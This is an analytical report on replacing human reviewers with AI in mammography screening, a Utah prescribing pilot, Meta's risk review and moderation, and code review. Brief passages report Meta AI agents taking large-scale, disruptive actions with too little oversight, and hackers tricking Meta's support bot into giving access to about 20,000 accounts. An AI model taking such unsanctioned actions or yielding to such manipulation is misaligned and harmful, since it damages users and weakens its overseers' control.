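| Courts | Forced the government's concession in 2019 | A lawsuit came four months before the change | Ordered disclosure; no ruling on the main claim |
| Press | Heavy criticism from 2016; three more years of averaging | Local reports from 2015 | Exposed the tool in 2023; a Senate inquiry followed |

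In Australia, some people inside the government saw the problem but had no power to stop the scheme, and those in charge didn't want to hear about it. Appeals worked for the people who used them, but each successful appeal fixed only one debt and left one fewer angry person, which may have helped the scheme last longer. The lawsuits were more effective because they challenged the method itself, and the department couldn't end all of them by canceling a debt. But they were slow and started only after the harm had begun.

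These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they can't show how often checks succeed. If a government lawyer had talked a minister out of income averaging in 2014, there would have been no scheme and no royal commission, and few people would have heard about the lawyer's advice. A clerk who gets a faulty formula corrected in its first week is similarly unlikely to attract attention. To estimate how often checks succeed, researchers would have to choose a set of automated systems before knowing how they turned out and follow all of them.

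## Replacing the second reader in medical screening

Breast cancer screening is a rare case in which researchers followed everyone, including people whose results looked fine. It is also one of the few in which they ran a large randomized trial of replacing part of a human reviewer's role with AI.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because a single reader misses some cancers. In Germany the two read independently, but in Skåne, the Swedish region where the main trial took place, the second reader can see the first one's assessment. Cases that the readers disagree on or find difficult can go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

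In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do nearly 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

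For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Readers were told to examine the image first and switch on the marks only at the end, but they could see the risk score from the start. They were also told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists still made every final decision to clear or recall a woman and could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting. In the 342 cases where the software failed to process a mammogram, the woman got the usual care.

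The table combines Hernström's figures with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
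| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without breast cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

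The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less impressive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that it was "not powered to show superiority", according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

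Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may help the woman, but finding the second leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors and that they found no increase in the lowest-grade tumors that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. These findings are reassuring, but they don't show how many of the women benefited.

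The trial also changed two things at once, by removing the second reader from most mammograms and giving the remaining readers risk scores and marks. The whole package worked, but that doesn't show that the second reader had contributed nothing, because the AI's help may have more than made up for cancers that a second reader would have caught.

Single readers may have had the harder job. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. Suppose screening can find 60 cancers among 10,000 women. At 87%, the 1,000 mammograms scoring 10 contain about 52 of them, or one in 19, and the other 9,000 contain about eight, or one in more than 1,100. People tend to miss targets that rare. AI triage assigns the second reader to the mammograms with most of the cancers, but it leaves whoever reads the rest to do a duller task alone.

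### Other ways to use the AI

The German PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, kept both radiologists. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged mammograms it rated as normal and alerted radiologists when they cleared one it rated as highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were nearly the same.

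Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, rather than having women assigned at random, so they may have used it more often on some kinds of cases. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they couldn't account for unrecorded differences. The published results also don't include interval cancers, so they can't show how many cancers each group missed.

The alerts appeared for 3,959 mammograms, and radiologists agreed to reconsider 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. An alert that arrives after the radiologist has decided can correct an oversight without influencing the initial reading. But PRAIM provides little evidence on whether a program can do without its second reader, because the study didn't remove one.

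ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023), tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then count the cancers that each combination of readers would have found:

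| Readers before the consensus meeting | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have lost the eight cancers that only that radiologist flagged and gained the 19 that only the AI flagged. This is closer than MASAI to a direct comparison between a human second reader and an AI one. Every combination of readers assessed the same women, so differences between groups of patients can't explain the result.

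However, the arrangement with one radiologist was not actually used in the study. Both radiologists knew that a colleague was also reading, and either might have worked differently alone. Even in the row for the AI alone, people at the consensus meeting decided whom to recall.

### What carries over to other programs

The reduction in work is the easiest result to predict for other screening programs, because it follows from the cutoff. If two people read a tenth of mammograms and one person reads the rest, the average falls 45%, from 2 readings per woman to 1.1. The reduction in MASAI was 44.2%, including consensus meetings. The same change would save no work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

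Similar European programs would probably also detect more cancers with AI, though the size of the increase may differ. Detection rose in both Sweden and Germany, which used different software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites another non-randomized study in which detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%. But when MASAI's final figures came out, it was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

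The trial's 16 radiologists all worked at one unit, and most were very experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A program with less practiced staff might do worse with single reading, or it might gain more from the AI's marks. The trial enrolled women for only 20 months, too short a time to rule out a gradual loss of skill like the one suspected among Polish endoscopists.

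The women all came from one part of Sweden, and the trial used a single manufacturer's mammography machines. It did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI worked equally well across ethnic groups.

Software updates can change the result too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and a newer version gave 93.5% of them that score. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave about 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. Updating the AI therefore changes a program's review process somewhat, even if its written rules stay the same.

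### The checks that stayed

MASAI removed one check from most cases and kept several others:

| Check | What it did | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision by a radiologist | Ensured that a person judged every mammogram | A cancer that the AI scored low and the single reader missed |
| Consensus meeting | Let two radiologists settle a difficult case | A case that no reader thought difficult |
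| Cancer registry and medical records | Identified cancers in both groups | Unnecessary treatment of a harmless cancer |
| Safety limit | Gave the researchers a reason to stop if detection was too low | A decline that stayed above the limit |

The safety limit was loose. The researchers planned to check the results after 80,000 women had enrolled, by which time three-quarters of the women had already had their mammograms. To pass, the AI group's detection rate had to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000. Ordinary double reading found 5.1 per 1,000, so AI-supported screening could have found about 40% fewer cancers and still passed. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1, well above the limit.

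The registry was a much stronger check. Screening largely avoids the selective feedback that hides errors in most workplaces, because a missed cancer can keep growing after a radiologist clears a woman. If it causes symptoms, she will probably see a doctor, who has no stake in the original reading, and the diagnosis goes into the registry. Researchers can then link it to her screening record, whether or not she complains.

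The original image also still exists, so radiologists can look for signs that the first readers missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) did this for 119 interval cancers in a Swiss program and found visible signs of cancer on the earlier mammogram in 37 of them (31%). The other 82 showed none, so the interval cancer rate does not measure human error alone. A radiologist who already knows that a woman has cancer may also see signs that were far from obvious at the time.

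This kind of feedback is slow and requires many participants. MASAI finished enrolling in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Among more than 100,000 women, there were only 175 interval cancers, too few to distinguish a moderate improvement from a slight deterioration. A program that updates its software every year would always be getting results for an old version.

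### Withdrawing review in stages

A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 goes further than MASAI because it gradually removes the only human reviewer. In the pilot, the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild or moderate acne, based on photographs and health information. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

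A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterward, every day. This second stage ends at the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

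These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. The table shows the chance that at least one error occurs among the patients whose prescriptions physicians review, if errors are independent:

| How often the AI makes a given error | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 patients | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
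| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The physician also has to notice the error. A physician who notices 60% of errors has a 45% chance of finding a one-in-100 error among the first 100 patients, compared with 63% for one who notices every error. Errors that affect only certain people are even harder to find. If 5% of patients have a skin condition that looks like acne, the first 100 patients will include about five with that condition.

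Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. These are company figures, and agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation was right. The first stage also couldn't confirm the agreement rate with much precision. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

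The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the AI gets worse. If a software update made it err on 2% of patients and physicians checked 20 random prescriptions a week, each week's sample would have only a 33% chance of containing an error. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 20 patients would get a wrong one each week until somebody noticed.

That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams. The wrong cream usually does only minor, reversible harm, and patients check in weekly and go to a clinician if they don't improve. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs that can seriously harm one patient in 1,000.

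The pilot also has weaker safeguards than MASAI in some respects. It has no randomly assigned comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with a doctor. The press accounts describe stages based on patient numbers. They mention no error rate that would stop the pilot, though the company's safety protocol may set one. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed, but these might not include a bad reaction if the patient quits the app and sees another doctor about it.

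Nolla has a financial reason to be careful. Its 12-month agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

A planned withdrawal of review may not happen on schedule. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI help renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorizing every request.

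## Meta's replacement of risk reviewers and content moderators

Utah's regulators receive monthly reports while Nolla withdraws its physicians from review. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been withdrawing people from two much larger review roles, mostly on terms it set itself. One group checked new products for risks before launch, and the other checked posts and advertisements against Meta's rules. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and Meta's own announcements, so it is much easier to establish what Meta changed than whether its decisions got worse.

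### Product risk review

Until 2025, Meta's product teams needed approval from risk assessors before releasing an update to billions of users. The assessors checked whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm minors or help spread false information, and people did almost all of this work.

Executives thought the reviews slowed launches. The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* (2025) described an internal post that reduced privacy teams' authority to delay a product. Product teams would get the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable.

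In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that it had obtained internal documents showing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, describe the new sequence:

1. The product team completes a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and sets requirements for dealing with them.
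3. The product team verifies that it has met the requirements, then launches.

A person still reviews some projects, for example when they involve new risks or the team wants more feedback, but the team building the product decides whether to request that review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He also said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

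Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for novel and complex issues. The documents showed, however, that it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, because some changes in sensitive areas carry little risk, such as a new button color in the settings for teenagers. But under the new process, deciding which projects are low-risk starts with answers from the team that wants to launch them.

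*Meta denies using AI in risk decisions* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that in June, after British campaigners complained to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Meta denied using AI to make any decisions about risk. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, wrote that month that the company's tool flags the legal and policy requirements for a product but doesn't decide on risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

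That is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision", unless Meta means the software lists requirements and the product team makes the decision. Even then, most launches no longer need an independent assessor's approval. The team that benefits from launching now does part of the assessor's job, which may matter more than how good the AI is.

Meta cut its risk staff that autumn. In an October memo that Business Insider obtained, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that automated processes had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so Meta needed fewer people in some areas. Several employees told the New York Times that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or being reassigned. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that Protti wrote about automation, not specifically AI, and that Meta had gone through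 several rounds of hiring and layoffs since 2020. The memo therefore doesn't show how many of these jobs AI replaced.

Meta gave a fuller account in March 2026. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti writes that AI usually does a first pass, filling in documents, finding the relevant requirements and scanning product plans and code for problems. Experts check its accuracy and focus on novel and high-impact cases. Manual processes are meant to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti describes the results as clearly better but doesn't give error rates or specify how often an expert checks a project before launch.

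Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, so even a low error rate matters. Suppose there are 30,000 reviews and 90% of them involve no human reviewer. If the AI missed a serious risk in one of every 1,000 automated reviews, 27 dangerous changes would launch each year. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, but an audit of a random 2% would have only a 42% chance of including at least one of the 27. To find such rare failures, Meta would have to concentrate its audits on the most dangerous kinds of projects or test the system with deliberately planted errors.

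Meta's human reviewers also let serious problems through. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the privacy group EPIC discuss an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the policy, as had its chief ethicist.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji overstate the limits of current models when they argue that AI can't identify new risks because it only repeats patterns from its training. Their narrower concern is reasonable, because a model trained on Meta's past approvals could learn to approve similar policies. But the chatbot case shows that restoring human reviewers wouldn't be enough if they approved whatever the company's leaders wanted.

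### Content moderation

For years, Meta has used software to find spam and abuse and paid contractors such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said it would do this only where the AI consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

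In Meta's published early results, one AI system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta chose these examples, so they don't show how well AI moderates other content.

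By June, language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review, according to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the plans. According to the summary of that report in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, AI would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the target to content review in general.

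The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the reason and said the AI was better. Some employees thought the company was moving too fast, with too little oversight and inadequate measures of performance. Meta disputed this too.

The models had learned partly from people's decisions on appeals. As people make fewer decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples to teach its models about changes in slang or politics. It could keep some reviewers just to label a sample of difficult posts, though that would reduce the savings.

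In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. They said the AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. They also said users found it harder to get mistakes corrected, and "skeleton teams" were doing the remaining human work.

Summaries of the Guardian's report disagree about the size of these teams. Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff left, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some by half or two-thirds. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had by then canceled a second wave of company-wide layoffs because its AI agents underdelivered.

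The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, or about six times as many per month. The increase could reflect more wrongful removals or more people reporting takedowns to the group, and some of the accounts may have broken Meta's rules. Similarly, what the employees said is good evidence that particular failures happened, but not of how common they were.

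### Checking Meta's figures

Meta told the Guardian in response that its newer AI makes, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and finds 10% more violations. This is a much smaller improvement than in the tests Meta publicized in March. Meta had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, so the "latest tests" it cited in November may not have been new.

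The figures could be accurate and the employees could still be right. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI changes that rate as follows:

| Languages | Share of decisions | Change in mistakes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Those the AI handles well | 90% | 20% fewer |
| Those it handles badly | 10% | 50% more |
| All | 100% | 13% fewer |

The employee who handles complaints in one of the second group of languages would see moderation getting much worse, while the company's average improved.

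The number of errors can also rise even as the error rate falls. If people wrongly remove 100 of every 1,000 posts they take down, AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 87. But if the AI reviewed more posts and took down 2,000, it would wrongly remove 174.

To assess the comparison, outsiders would need to know how Meta chose the test posts, how many there were and who decided the right answers. They would also need separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations, for each language and type of content, with the total number of decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing AI with the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the 13% comes from that comparison, it is more impressive than the same improvement over hurried contractors would be.

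It would also need to identify the model. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the tests have taken place since March and that Meta had recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark. Results for one model may not apply to the other.

Meta probably has much of this information. It already measures precision, the share of its removals that were correct, by having people label a sample of removals. It reports a 95% confidence range with each estimate, and it may have two people judge the same post and a third settle disagreements. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company calculates precision for different parts of the platform and combines the results with the number of removals in each. Meta could do the same for decisions by AI and by people.

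Meta's reported error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. For the same quarter, its precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. So up to about one removal in ten was a mistake, and the two platforms together wrongly removed more than 52 million posts. The 0.1% figure is low because its denominator includes hundreds of billions of posts that Meta took no action on.

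Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* adds that wrongful removals more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025. The increase came before the March announcement, so the wider deployment that followed can't have caused it. But it means that comparing 2026 with late 2025 could make the new systems look good merely because the starting point was bad.

Meta is also beginning to use AI to estimate how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. If the moderation model doesn't detect a new code word for a drug, it will leave the posts up. A similar model used to measure the results may miss the same posts and produce an estimate that is too low. Having people label a random sample of posts would guard against this.

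### Who can still stop a mistake

Six checks remain on one or both of these roles:

| Check | Who can start it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of novel products | Often the product team | Before launch |
| Privacy review under a federal order | Meta, which has to conduct it; outside auditors follow up | Before launch, with audits afterward |
| Separate EU process | Meta's European headquarters | Before launch in the EU |
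| User appeal | The person who lost a post or account | After the removal |
| Oversight Board | A user or Meta can submit a case; the Board chooses | Usually after the harm |
| Press and employee disclosure | An employee or reporter with evidence | Usually after the decision, sometimes before harm |

Expert review of novel products could prevent the most harm, because it comes before launch and can cover any kind of risk. But a team has to recognize that its project is unusual before it can ask for help, and asking may delay the launch. Meta could show that this check works by publishing how many projects reach an expert and how many of those are changed or stopped as a result. So far, the main evidence is the company's statement that its experts focus on novel products.

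Meta can't simply abolish privacy review, because it is under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Meta settled with the FTC in 2012 over its handling of personal information, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. The 2019 agreement requires independent audits every other year until 2039. The fine is evidence that the FTC can enforce its orders, though it came only after Meta had broken one.

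Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). The figure reflects effort but doesn't show how many problems the program catches. An audit could measure this by having experts review a sample of projects that only the AI had assessed. The order specifically protects privacy, so it may not stop a product that harms teenagers without misusing their data.

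The EU process may keep more people involved. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland remains responsible for decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU, according to an internal announcement obtained by NPR. Staff there could stop a harmful feature before Europeans get it, though Meta could still launch it elsewhere. There is no public count of the features they have stopped.

Britain is outside this arrangement. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* that Ofcom officials would accept help from AI as long as people remained accountable for the process. Ofcom said it was reviewing the campaigners' concerns, and that the staff who complete, review and approve a risk assessment must sign it. Their signatures make them identifiable but don't prove that they examined the assessment.

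User appeals cover far more decisions than any expert could review, and the person appealing knows the context of the post. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), human reviewers usually handle these appeals. Meta promises that a person will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it doesn't promise this for every deleted post. The employees who spoke to the Guardian thought users now had more trouble getting mistakes fixed.

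An older case shows that successful appeals don't necessarily correct the system. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a database of prohibited images, and software automatically removed copies. The Verge (2022) reported that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case. As with Robodebt, successful appeals fixed individual decisions but not the rule that produced them. Meta publishes how much content users appeal and how much it restores, but it would also need to show that repeated reversals lead it to correct the cause.

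AI in customer support can create new risks for the same users. Meta's support assistant helps people find their appeal options, reset passwords and recover accounts. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A person whose account was stolen this way would especially need to reach a human.

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions, and the Board can reverse them. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes these rulings as binding on Meta, and its 2026 cases include a reversal of Meta's decision on a reported AI-generated sexualized video. The Board also got the Colombian cartoon removed from the database, so it can sometimes fix the cause of an error as well as a single post. But it chooses a limited number of cases, often after the harm has happened.

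In June 2026 the Board published its first review of a permanently disabled account. It upheld Meta's decision, which followed severe threats against a journalist, but raised broader concerns about transparency and due process (*Oversight Board Highlights Due Process and Transparency Concerns*, 2026). The review shows that the Board still examines important decisions, but it can't show how often Meta disables the wrong accounts.

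The Board could do more if it tested the AI itself. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed AI's potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare people from viewing horrific material. They also asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, and offered to assess the systems independently. Such an assessment could find a fault before thousands of users had to appeal.

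Press reports have produced the quickest visible reactions. Within a week of NPR's report on risk reviews, a group of British organizations wrote to Ofcom. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025) reproduces the letter. Meta issued its denial three days later. According to Molly Rose Foundation's *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025), Meta announced changes that August to protect children from its chatbots, apparently in response to a Reuters investigation.

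The chatbot changes came after the harmful policy was in use, but NPR published its report while Meta was still introducing automated risk review. Disclosure can therefore come early enough to prevent some harm if employees know about a plan and are willing to talk. Two of NPR's sources had already left Meta and still asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Cutting reviewers also weakens this check because it leaves fewer people who could refuse to approve a dangerous product or tell a reporter about it.

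## Code review and monitoring by AI at software companies and AI labs

Meta's risk assessors judged whether a product should launch. Its engineers do a more routine kind of review, as do engineers at most large software companies. Before a change to the code takes effect, a second engineer reads it and can reject it. AI now writes a large share of this code, and companies increasingly use AI to review it too.

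### What a second engineer does

Suppose an engineer at a health insurer changes how the claims software rounds payments. A colleague who reviews the change may notice that it rounds refunds the wrong way. The colleague also learns how the rounding works, and can fix it when the first engineer is on vacation. And because a second person must approve the change, no single engineer, whether careless or dishonest, can change what the insurer pays.

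Engineers usually say they review code to find defects, but in Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Many of the others suggested clearer code or helped people understand the change.

An AI reviewer can look for defects. But if no person reads the change, nobody on the team learns how it works, and the second approval comes from software that nobody can hold responsible.

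Reviewers also don't get more time when there is more code to review. In a 2018 study of Google, Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found that engineers spent about three hours a week reviewing changes. If AI triples the number of changes per engineer and each takes as long to review, engineers would need about nine hours. A company that won't spare the time has to let changes wait or accept hastier reviews.

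Reviews also get harder because an engineer who submits AI-written code may not be able to tell the reviewer why it works a certain way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes developers becoming "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review, which makes even simple problems hard to find. It also cites evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (checks on small pieces of the program). Developers who took that shortcut would have missed every hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, where the faulty code passed its tests.

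DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, has linked AI adoption to less stable releases. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) presents DORA's findings and lists code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to get past. The research relies on surveys, so it can't show that AI caused the instability.

### Meta's restructuring plan and its incidents

In August 2026, Reuters published internal figures from Meta that quantify this problem, from a period when the company was trying to hand much of its employees' work to AI. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan executives drew up at a retreat in January. Under the plan, AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise them. Executives explored cutting many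 teams by as much as 60%, with one round of changes in May and another in November.

Meta planned to replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June. TechSpot describes an earlier pilot in which each pod had two or three engineers and a designer. In a pod with two engineers, only one other engineer on the team can review a change, and that person is also busy supervising AI agents.

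Meta confirmed the plan but said the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams, and that it never intended to cut the whole company by that much. On May 19, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for the November round. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week.

The internal figures compare 2026 with the year before:

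| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the first two figures to a June post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and the remaining two to other internal posts. Meta declined to comment on the data.

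These numbers are ambiguous evidence about the reliability of AI-written code, though people have mostly read them as proof that it is unreliable. Code changes more than tripled while incidents rose 40%, so incidents per code change fell by about 56%. Incidents per new feature rose only about 3%. These ratios are rough because the code changes counted were only in internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incidents may have started elsewhere.

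Neither ratio is clearly the right one. If AI agents split the same work into more and smaller changes, incidents per change will fall even if the software is no safer. Incidents per feature are closer to what users care about, and by that measure Meta's software was about as reliable as before. But the average incident took about 21% more staff time, which could mean that incidents had become more serious or that the people handling them knew the systems less well.

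Some evidence suggests that AI contributed to the incidents. As early as March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the growth in AI-generated code. An April post said that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Both warnings came before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't explain them.

But Meta also lost many of the people who would have caught or repaired mistakes. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data-labeling work around the time of the layoffs. Some of these engineers had essential knowledge of their systems, and their departure alone could have made incidents more common and slower to fix. Many of those who stayed believed they were training their replacements, which probably made it harder to concentrate.

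To separate these causes, Meta would have to compare teams that used AI heavily but kept their engineers with teams that lost engineers but used less AI. It may have the data, but the published totals combine all teams.

Cornelißen draws the hopeful conclusion that Meta recognized the problem in its own data and canceled the second round of cuts. This may be too generous, since Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Bosworth's post came out after Zuckerberg had done so, although executives may have seen the data earlier.

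### The checks that catch bad code

Meta may have been more exposed than its competitors. Orosz writes in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026) that before AI, the company had surprisingly little automated testing for its size, but one of the industry's most sophisticated systems for releasing changes automatically.

In a staged release, a company sends a new version of its software to a small share of users and watches for problems before sending it to everyone else. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the old version. This works whether a person or an AI wrote the code, even if no one has read it.

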